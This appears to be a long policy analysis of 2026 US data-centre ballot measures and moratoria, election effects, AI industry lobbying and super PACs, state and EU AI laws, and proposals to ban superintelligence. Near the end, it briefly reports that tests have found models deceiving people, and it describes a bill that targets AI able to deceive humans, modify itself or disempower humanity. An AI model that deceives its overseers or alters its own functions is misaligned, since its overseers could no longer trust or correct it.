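None of the ten states in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) voted to ban data centres, although its full headline says they all did. The measures applied to single communities, and many restricted only large projects. A common version, especially in the Midwest, capped a data centre's electricity demand at 25 megawatts. That allows an ordinary data centre but not a campus that trains frontier models, which can need hundreds of megawatts or more. A Maine measure imposed a 180-day moratorium. One in Kansas banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

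Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people where Amazon had planned a $2 billion data centre, more than 78 per cent voted for a 25-megawatt cap, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. In Upper Sandusky, officials first told organisers they needed 155 valid signatures to get their measure on the ballot, then said the city charter required 212, which left them 20 short. The organisers collected more hours before the deadline and qualified with 17 to spare. More than 76 per cent of voters backed the measure.

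Mokyr's formula for social decisions includes referendums, but they usually carry little weight in decisions about technology. In these towns they carried a great deal, so neighbours who might have lost to a company's lawyers at a planning hearing won easily. The margins are less informative about the rest of the country, since measures reached the ballot mainly where people were already angry enough to organise. State law may also protect projects that already have approval. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that Ohio's local bans could block about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, or less if approved projects are exempt.

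### The new governors

Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. She promised to impose a moratorium on new data centres, end their tax breaks, and give local communities a say in whether they are built. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) explains that she can largely impose the moratorium herself. The other promises probably need a law, and Republicans still control the state senate.

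Amy Acton won the governor's race in Ohio after supporting a statewide moratorium on data centres. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had also campaigned partly on a moratorium, won in Georgia, ending more than two decades of Republican control of the governor's office. A year earlier, Georgia's voters had elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates electricity companies. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said the cost of living was the issue voters raised most and that data centres were "a very close second".

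From January, Democratic governors will lead states with 77 per cent of the data centre capacity that companies have announced for 2027 to 2030. But Rystad Energy notes that most of the winners promised to make data centres pay for their effect on the grid, rather than promising to stop them.

### Did data centres decide the races?

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were important to their vote for Congress, with 23 per cent calling them "crucial" and 33 per cent a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). However, voters can call several issues major, and the economy, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Voters who cared about data centres may also have chosen the same party for other reasons.

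Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, based on the magazine's earlier scores for every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). This looks like stronger evidence than it is, because the article did not report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, 15 chosen at random would include about 12. The losses may also reflect party rather than data centres, since it was a bad year for Republicans, who averaged 3.64 on data centres against 1.97 for Democrats. Newsweek also published the morning after the election, and its Senate figures are inconsistent, since it describes two boosters among five defeated senators as 60 per cent.

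Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican, according to researchers writing in The Conversation. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is the best evidence that the issue won votes, but it can't show whether people opposed data centres before they chose a candidate. Some may have adopted the view because they heard it from candidates they already liked, in a campaign with $173 million of advertisements about data centres.

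Opposition to data centres probably helped Democrats a little in many places, and perhaps enough to matter in a close contest, but nobody has shown that it changed the result of any particular race. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. Abbott turned against data centres in the summer and still lost, although Hinojosa told voters that his change of position was a ploy.

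Some politicians became more receptive to opposition to data centres around the 2026 elections. In July, four Democrats in New Mexico proposed a moratorium, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor and the chair of the House finance committee, an early backer of Project Jupiter, both supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The White House had treated data centres as a national priority, but three days after the election Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, reportedly said that communities should decide.

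### State moratoria and the Texas grid pause

Before the election, New York announced a halt to state environmental permits for the largest data centres in a release from Governor Kathy Hochul's office (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Texas then introduced two pauses of its own, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes. Most of the other statewide plans have to wait until January, when new governors take office and legislatures meet. Boan's *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* describes one of these plans.

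| State | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | No state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, for up to a year | Signed 14 July |
| Texas | No approvals to connect data centres of 75 megawatts or more to the grid | Began 3 August; no public sign that it has ended |
| Texas | No environmental permits for data centres | Began 21 September; ended in mid-November |
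| Texas | New moratorium until the legislature passes protections | Promised from 19 January |
| New Mexico | Executive order pausing new large projects, and a moratorium bill that may run for 18 months | Order promised for the governor's first day; bill in draft |
| Arizona | Moratorium on new data centres | Democrats plan to take it up in January |

Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in August, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections the same day. This pause matters more than the one on permits, because a data centre with a permit but no grid connection won't have enough power unless it generates its own. ERCOT must report by 10 December, and state regulators will discuss its findings a week later.

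KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of projects responded to the audit. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use and noise levels, but only six projects were willing, partly because the request also covered their exact locations.

Pauses do not always prevent approvals. After Abbott stopped environmental permits, the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic system. Arizona's budget suspended tax breaks for data centres for three years, but the state's attorney general said a state agency had approved 107 applications before the suspension began. Texas developers now have a similar reason to apply before Hinojosa takes office.

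### How long a delay would result

Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of the capacity planned in the United States, and Texas alone about 25 per cent. Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide* (2026) reports both figures. Suppose, as a severe case, that all 45 per cent disappeared, and that AI developers were left with 55 per cent of the computing power they would otherwise have had. Suppose also that this happened only once, and that computing power then went back to growing by a factor of $g$ each year. The delay in years is the time it takes to make up the loss:

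$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.55)}{\ln g}$$

If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the delay is about eight months. If it grows five times a year, the delay is about four and a half months. The delays are short because an industry growing this fast can quickly replace even a loss of nearly half. These estimates assume this range of growth rates and that progress in AI depends on computing power alone. Better algorithms would shorten the delay.

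The 45 per cent figure is also much too high for a forecast, because it measures where companies plan to build, not how much capacity they will lose. It also leaves out existing data centres. In October, Goldman expected American capacity to reach 64 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 90 by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). Removing 45 per cent of the 26 gigawatts added in 2027 would leave about 78 gigawatts, or 87 per cent of the expected total. If computing power fell in the same proportion, the formula would give a delay of one to two months.

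Rystad Energy forecasts an even smaller effect. It expects a new Texas moratorium to delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity if the moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. If the pauses continued for another year, capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177, which the same formula converts to a delay of nine to sixteen days. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on, and Rystad expects slow building work to delay far more of it than politics will.

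Other analysts have published much larger estimates. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that the August pause could also cost projects up to $15 billion. Much of the gap probably comes from how each firm treats speculative projects, to which Rystad gives little or no weight. By August, developers had asked ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts of connections, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. In September, ERCOT excluded 302 gigawatts of requests from its first group study.

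The delay could be smaller than any of these estimates of lost capacity implies, because developers can build in other states or abroad, although Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. Developers can also avoid relying on a grid operator by generating their own electricity on site, as is planned for about half of the capacity in development in Texas. So far this has not let them avoid the state's permit pause, which covered the air permits that generators need. A company short of computers could also keep its largest training run going by cutting back on something else, such as free chatbots.

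Lasting restrictions would do more damage than the formula allows for, because they would also reduce the growth rate. If computing power doubled each year instead of growing 2.5 times, a year's progress on the old schedule would take about 16 months, so the delay would increase by four months for each such year. Rystad thinks the most durable change is the price of reserving space on the grid. From January, Virginia will require new large electricity customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, which could come to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Many speculative developers can't afford that, though large technology companies can.

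The effect of investors' fears is harder to model. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* warned before the vote that companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars assuming rapid growth, and that pauses could upset their business models. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq share index fell more than 5 per cent by midday, and an index of companies that rent out AI computers fell 12 per cent. If such companies could no longer borrow, construction would slow even in states that welcome it. But AI shares were already falling before the election. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* notes that a Goldman basket of them lost 15 per cent in October. Three weeks after the election, Goldman still thought that the United States could add 52 gigawatts in 2028 alone, according to Reuters' *US data centre boom through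 2028 will lift power and gas demand*.

### What opponents would accept

Most of the reasons people gave the researchers in August were local. Developers could deal with many of them by paying for their own power lines, using less water and building further from houses. If a data centre made its neighbours' electricity cheaper, some of the opposition would probably disappear. In October Trump suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend", and New York is using its pause to write a framework for such payments.

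Some people would oppose a local data centre even if they were made a good offer. CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their area. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. People who distrust AI may cite water because that is the objection a planning board will listen to.

Leaders of the local opposition mostly want better terms. "It is not that I hate data centers," Hinojosa told CNN after her victory, adding that communities must be able to walk away from a deal to get what they need. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the New Mexico legislators who proposed the moratorium in July, worries that its new supporters will use it to weaken the rules that follow. Even strong rules on water and electricity would not limit what a company trains once its data centre is running.

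## Industry money and the fight over AI regulation

AI companies and their investors have far more money than the towns that vote against data centres, but disagree about which laws they want. By 2026 two factions of the AI industry were paying for advertisements against each other's candidates.

### What each part of the industry wants

Frontier AI developers generally prefer one national set of rules to separate rules in each of the fifty US states, but they differ on how strict those rules should be. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier models, while OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

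Meta and the French company Mistral have published models that anyone can download. A company can't recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them, so open-model companies resist rules that would make them responsible for later misuse.

Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, gains from having more customers and fights limits on where it can sell. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls.

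The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI and in many young companies that could not afford lawyers in every state, wants light rules. Banks, hospitals and employers that buy AI worry about some laws that hold them responsible for decisions recommended by somebody else's software. They tend to want lawmakers to shift that responsibility to the developer or postpone it.

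### The attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, would save money for companies that operate nationwide. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued in a debate that conflicting state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

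In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban's main supporter in the Senate, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. By November, Republicans were looking for another bill to add similar language to (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

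That attempt failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers EPIC, a civil liberties group that has made this argument against each federal move, including a statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in July 2026.

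Federal pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's AI law before any court ruled on it. The state passed the broad law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Colorado businesses had also been fighting the original law, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change.

In Utah, a Republican legislator named Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate majority leader. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the White House's opposition to his bill evidently didn't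 turn his voters against him.

### What the state laws require

Other states went ahead with AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the week after Trump's order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it. The table shows what California, New York and Illinois require. Two of the laws regulate frontier developers directly, and the two Illinois laws regulate particular uses.

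| Law | Who must obey | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; tell the state about catastrophic risks from models used internally; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
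| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours; register with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois therapy law, 2025 | Anyone who offers therapy, including a developer | Do not offer a chatbot as a therapist | $10,000 per violation |
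| Illinois employment law, in force since January 2026 | Employers; no direct duty on developers | Tell workers when AI helps decide on hiring or dismissal; do not use AI that discriminates | Damages and civil penalties |

California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must explain how they handle such risks, but no law in the table limits how capable their models may become.

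Earlier bills in California and New York would have gone further than the laws those states enacted. In 2024 California's legislature voted to ban developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's disclosure law before she signed. Keeping these bans out of law may be the industry's most important success so far, because the bans could have stopped the release of a particular model.

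### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* notes that the accord has no explicit provisions on legal liability or enforcement, and treats the signing as evidence that Silicon Valley now holds political power.

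The signatories also included Anthropic, which wants binding rules, so the accord wasn't simply a way to avoid them. It might be indirectly enforceable, since the FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about its own practices. But the FTC would have to choose to sue, and meanwhile a company could cite the accord as a reason Congress doesn't need to act.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It supports light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. By April 2026 it claimed to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's tracker, however, shows $80.8 million in reported contributions. Unpaid pledges and a nonprofit arm that does not have to disclose its donors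 could explain the gap.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. They cancelled the second gift after criticism from OpenAI employees who favour stricter regulation, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει*. OpenAI told reporters that Brockman gave in a personal capacity, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026*.

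The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and more freedom for states. Its nonprofit arm said in June 2026 that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given at least $20 million of that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition matters less than it might seem, because using Anthropic's money for other work leaves more of other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PACs.

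Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where a party picks its candidate and few people vote. According to CNBC's count to 20 October, summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, Leading the Future spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million in the general election. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent slightly more in total, with $32.1 million in primaries and $6.9 million in the general election.

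| Race | Leading the Future and its arms | Groups for stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Over $1 million against Flint | Flint lost |
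| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th district | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz in the primary | $857,000 for Scott Singer in the primary | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |

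Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act. He lost in June by 39 per cent to 35, although his supporters in the AI industry had outspent his opponents in the industry by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8 million spent against Bores did little to change the district's vote in Congress. The spending may have been meant to frighten other legislators. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes a critic who thinks the network wanted to intimidate politicians out of working on AI safety. Nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to propose, so this effect could be large or negligible.

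Graham was Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive seat in November. Its Republican arm supported her, and a new committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements in mid-October. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

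Safe seats make a super PAC's record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate was 91 per cent, while someone who backed the same favourites and picked at random in the competitive races would expect to win 90 per cent.

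The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes a bad year for Republicans generally, with anger over living costs and the war in Iran, so the losses don't prove that AI money repelled voters. The main Republican fund for Senate races lost its five most expensive contests, and Public First's Republicans mostly lost too. Still, the losses weaken the threat from a network that hoped to make politicians afraid of it. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

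### Europe's delay

Companies had more success in Brussels. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and businesses that use the software have duties too. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

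In June 2025 the European branch of CCIA, a technology industry group, asked for a pause in implementing the EU's AI Act, and Sweden's prime minister supported one. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Most of them ran businesses that buy AI. Their complaint was fair, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Consumer and digital rights groups objected that a delay would leave people unprotected while the systems were already in use.

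The delay has little bearing on superintelligence, because the omnibus did not postpone the act's separate duties for general models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and they require developers to test a model for serious risks if it is powerful enough.

### Does money block regulation, or does regulation protect the rich?

Many critics think industry money blocks rules most voters want. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and wealthy individuals before the midterms, and argues that such spending affects both who wins and what politicians do in office. In the CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, yet Congress has passed none. After its spending in 2024, the cryptocurrency industry got a law it wanted on stablecoins, which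 are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

The industry lost the Senate vote on pre-emption and could not stop the laws in California, New York and Connecticut. Its clearest gains came through closed negotiations over the text of bills, vetoes and postponements. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts this pattern, because few voters follow the details of a safety bill. Elections are a poor test of this kind of influence, so the November defeats don't show that lobbying has stopped working.

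Other critics think regulation itself serves the largest companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. If audits and safety reports cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on them, and one with $50 million would spend 20 per cent. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Citation Needed notes more cautiously that critics see a business advantage in the policies Anthropic supports.

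The current state laws don't fit this theory well. California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with over $500 million in revenue, so they exempt the start-ups that regulation would supposedly drive out of business. Anthropic does gain some advantage because it already published much of what the laws require, while a less careful rival may have to hire people to do it. But that advantage is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

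The theory would be a much stronger objection to a licensing system in which officials decided who could train the most powerful models, because existing developers would probably get the first licences and could help to write the tests. The theory also applies to pre-emption, though Sacks's side seldom mentions this. A weak federal law that barred states from passing stronger ones would protect the largest developers from public demands, whatever its effect on small companies.

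### What the new Congress can do

From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a Trump veto requires two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills need 60 Senate votes just to reach his desk, so at least four Republican senators must agree.

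Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. Committee chairs will be able to call hearings and subpoena companies' records, and Lau and colleagues list safety incidents at AI companies among the subjects Democrats plan to examine. This evidence could help a later bill or a private lawsuit. Some incoming chairs are already lobbying against a special committee on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

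Democrats have also changed the terms of pre-emption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

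In November, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her revised bill would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, one of the more likely routes to superintelligence. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

Trump could veto such a bill, but the states' laws would then remain in force. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and will have 30 governors in January. The industry has usually benefited when Congress did nothing, but each year of inaction may now bring more state laws. That gives companies that want a single set of rules a reason to accept stricter ones.

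## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence by law

California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans, but neither state prohibits them from building a superintelligence. Campaigners, scientists and a few legislators want a legal ban, but no country has passed one. Their demand grew out of a much smaller one in 2023 for a six-month pause.

### From a pause to a prohibition

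The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while they worked out shared safety rules with outside experts. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

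No laboratory observed the pause. Anthropic, Google and Meta all released stronger models before the end of the year, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI. A laboratory that stopped, unlike the geneticists of 1974, would have lost customers and staff to competitors that continued, and the letter provided no way to check on them. Six months was also so short that a laboratory between two large training runs could have complied without delaying anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak. He called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt, with air strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort.

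In October 2025 the institute tried again with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bengio signed again. The other signatories include his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

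Signing the 2025 statement is easier than obeying the 2023 letter would have been, because the letter covered work that laboratories were about to do, while the statement covers a machine that nobody has built. Any company can support a ban in principle and say that its current project falls outside it. The statement also does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions for lifting the ban have been met. If a tenth of experts always doubted that superintelligence was safe, people could argue indefinitely about whether the rest were a broad consensus.

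At present, a developer may proceed unless somebody assembles a majority to stop it, which is hard to do in American politics. Under the statement's two conditions, the developer's side would have to assemble the majority, and deadlock would keep the ban in place.

### The protest movement

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until someone knows how to make them safe. Its volunteers write to legislators and hold lawful demonstrations. In June 2025 they staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing a full safety report on it. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint in a letter. This was a modest success for PauseAI, but the complaint concerned a promise Google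 had already made, and Google kept selling the model.

Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at about the human level. This would stop development at an earlier point than the 2025 statement proposes. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and let the police arrest them, and the trials that follow give them an audience. In November 2025 the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena in one of these cases while he was on stage at a public event. In September 2025 one of the group's founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for about a month, but Anthropic did not change its plans.

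The movement's worst internal dispute came late that year when, according to one Stop AI leader, a co-founder punched him in an argument about the organisation. Stop AI expelled the co-founder, who then disappeared, and warned the police and OpenAI that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI's warning suggests its leaders knew that a movement has to work hard to keep its members peaceful when it tells them a company may kill everyone.

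Campaigners also disagree about how to treat people who work for AI companies. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, has criticised people in AI safety who work for these companies or defend them, because a campaign for a halt needs supporters who are independent of the developers. Others think sympathetic employees are useful, because an employee who says the work is dangerous is more convincing than a protester who has never seen it.

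Disagreement among supporters of a ban also makes the law hard to write. They range from Bannon to Sanders and agree on little beyond the demand for a halt. Sanders spoke on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. He wants a large new federal department to enforce a ban, and many conservatives who fear superintelligence would dislike the department almost as much as the technology.

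### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that would have stopped construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

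The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, one based on general ability and the other on danger, and bans any system that meets either definition. Both definitions changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the first definition covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The later definition is much harder to meet. Under the earlier one, a prosecutor could have argued that chatbots already on sale matched people across a broad range of tasks.

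The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the federal government. The September release added the destruction of humanity to this definition. A program that excelled only at hacking and biology might qualify, because the definition does not require a system to be better than people at most things.

The bill also bans what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This ban could affect companies soonest, because researchers have found existing models deceiving people in tests. A strict regulator might conclude that most frontier models were illegal as soon as the law took effect.

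The temporary pause would begin at once, whereas the permanent ban would take effect only when a superintelligence appears. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same figure to decide which general models need the strictest safety checks, and the threshold in California's law is ten times as high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover nearly every attempt to build a frontier model. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its safety rules. Developers would then submit their plans before starting work and need approval before release.

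According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the department could also inspect models before release and order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The bill forbids developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office compares this with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved and face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

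The international part is much less definite. American policy would be to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The pause at home would not wait for an agreement abroad, although Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had asked that it should.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also warns about the dangers of superintelligence, withheld its endorsement and asked for a more measured approach.

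Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November 2026, and they expire when the present Congress ends in early January. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, and one Democrat, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, has already called for the bill's three measures: a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. In one poll, about two thirds of likely voters supported the bill. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

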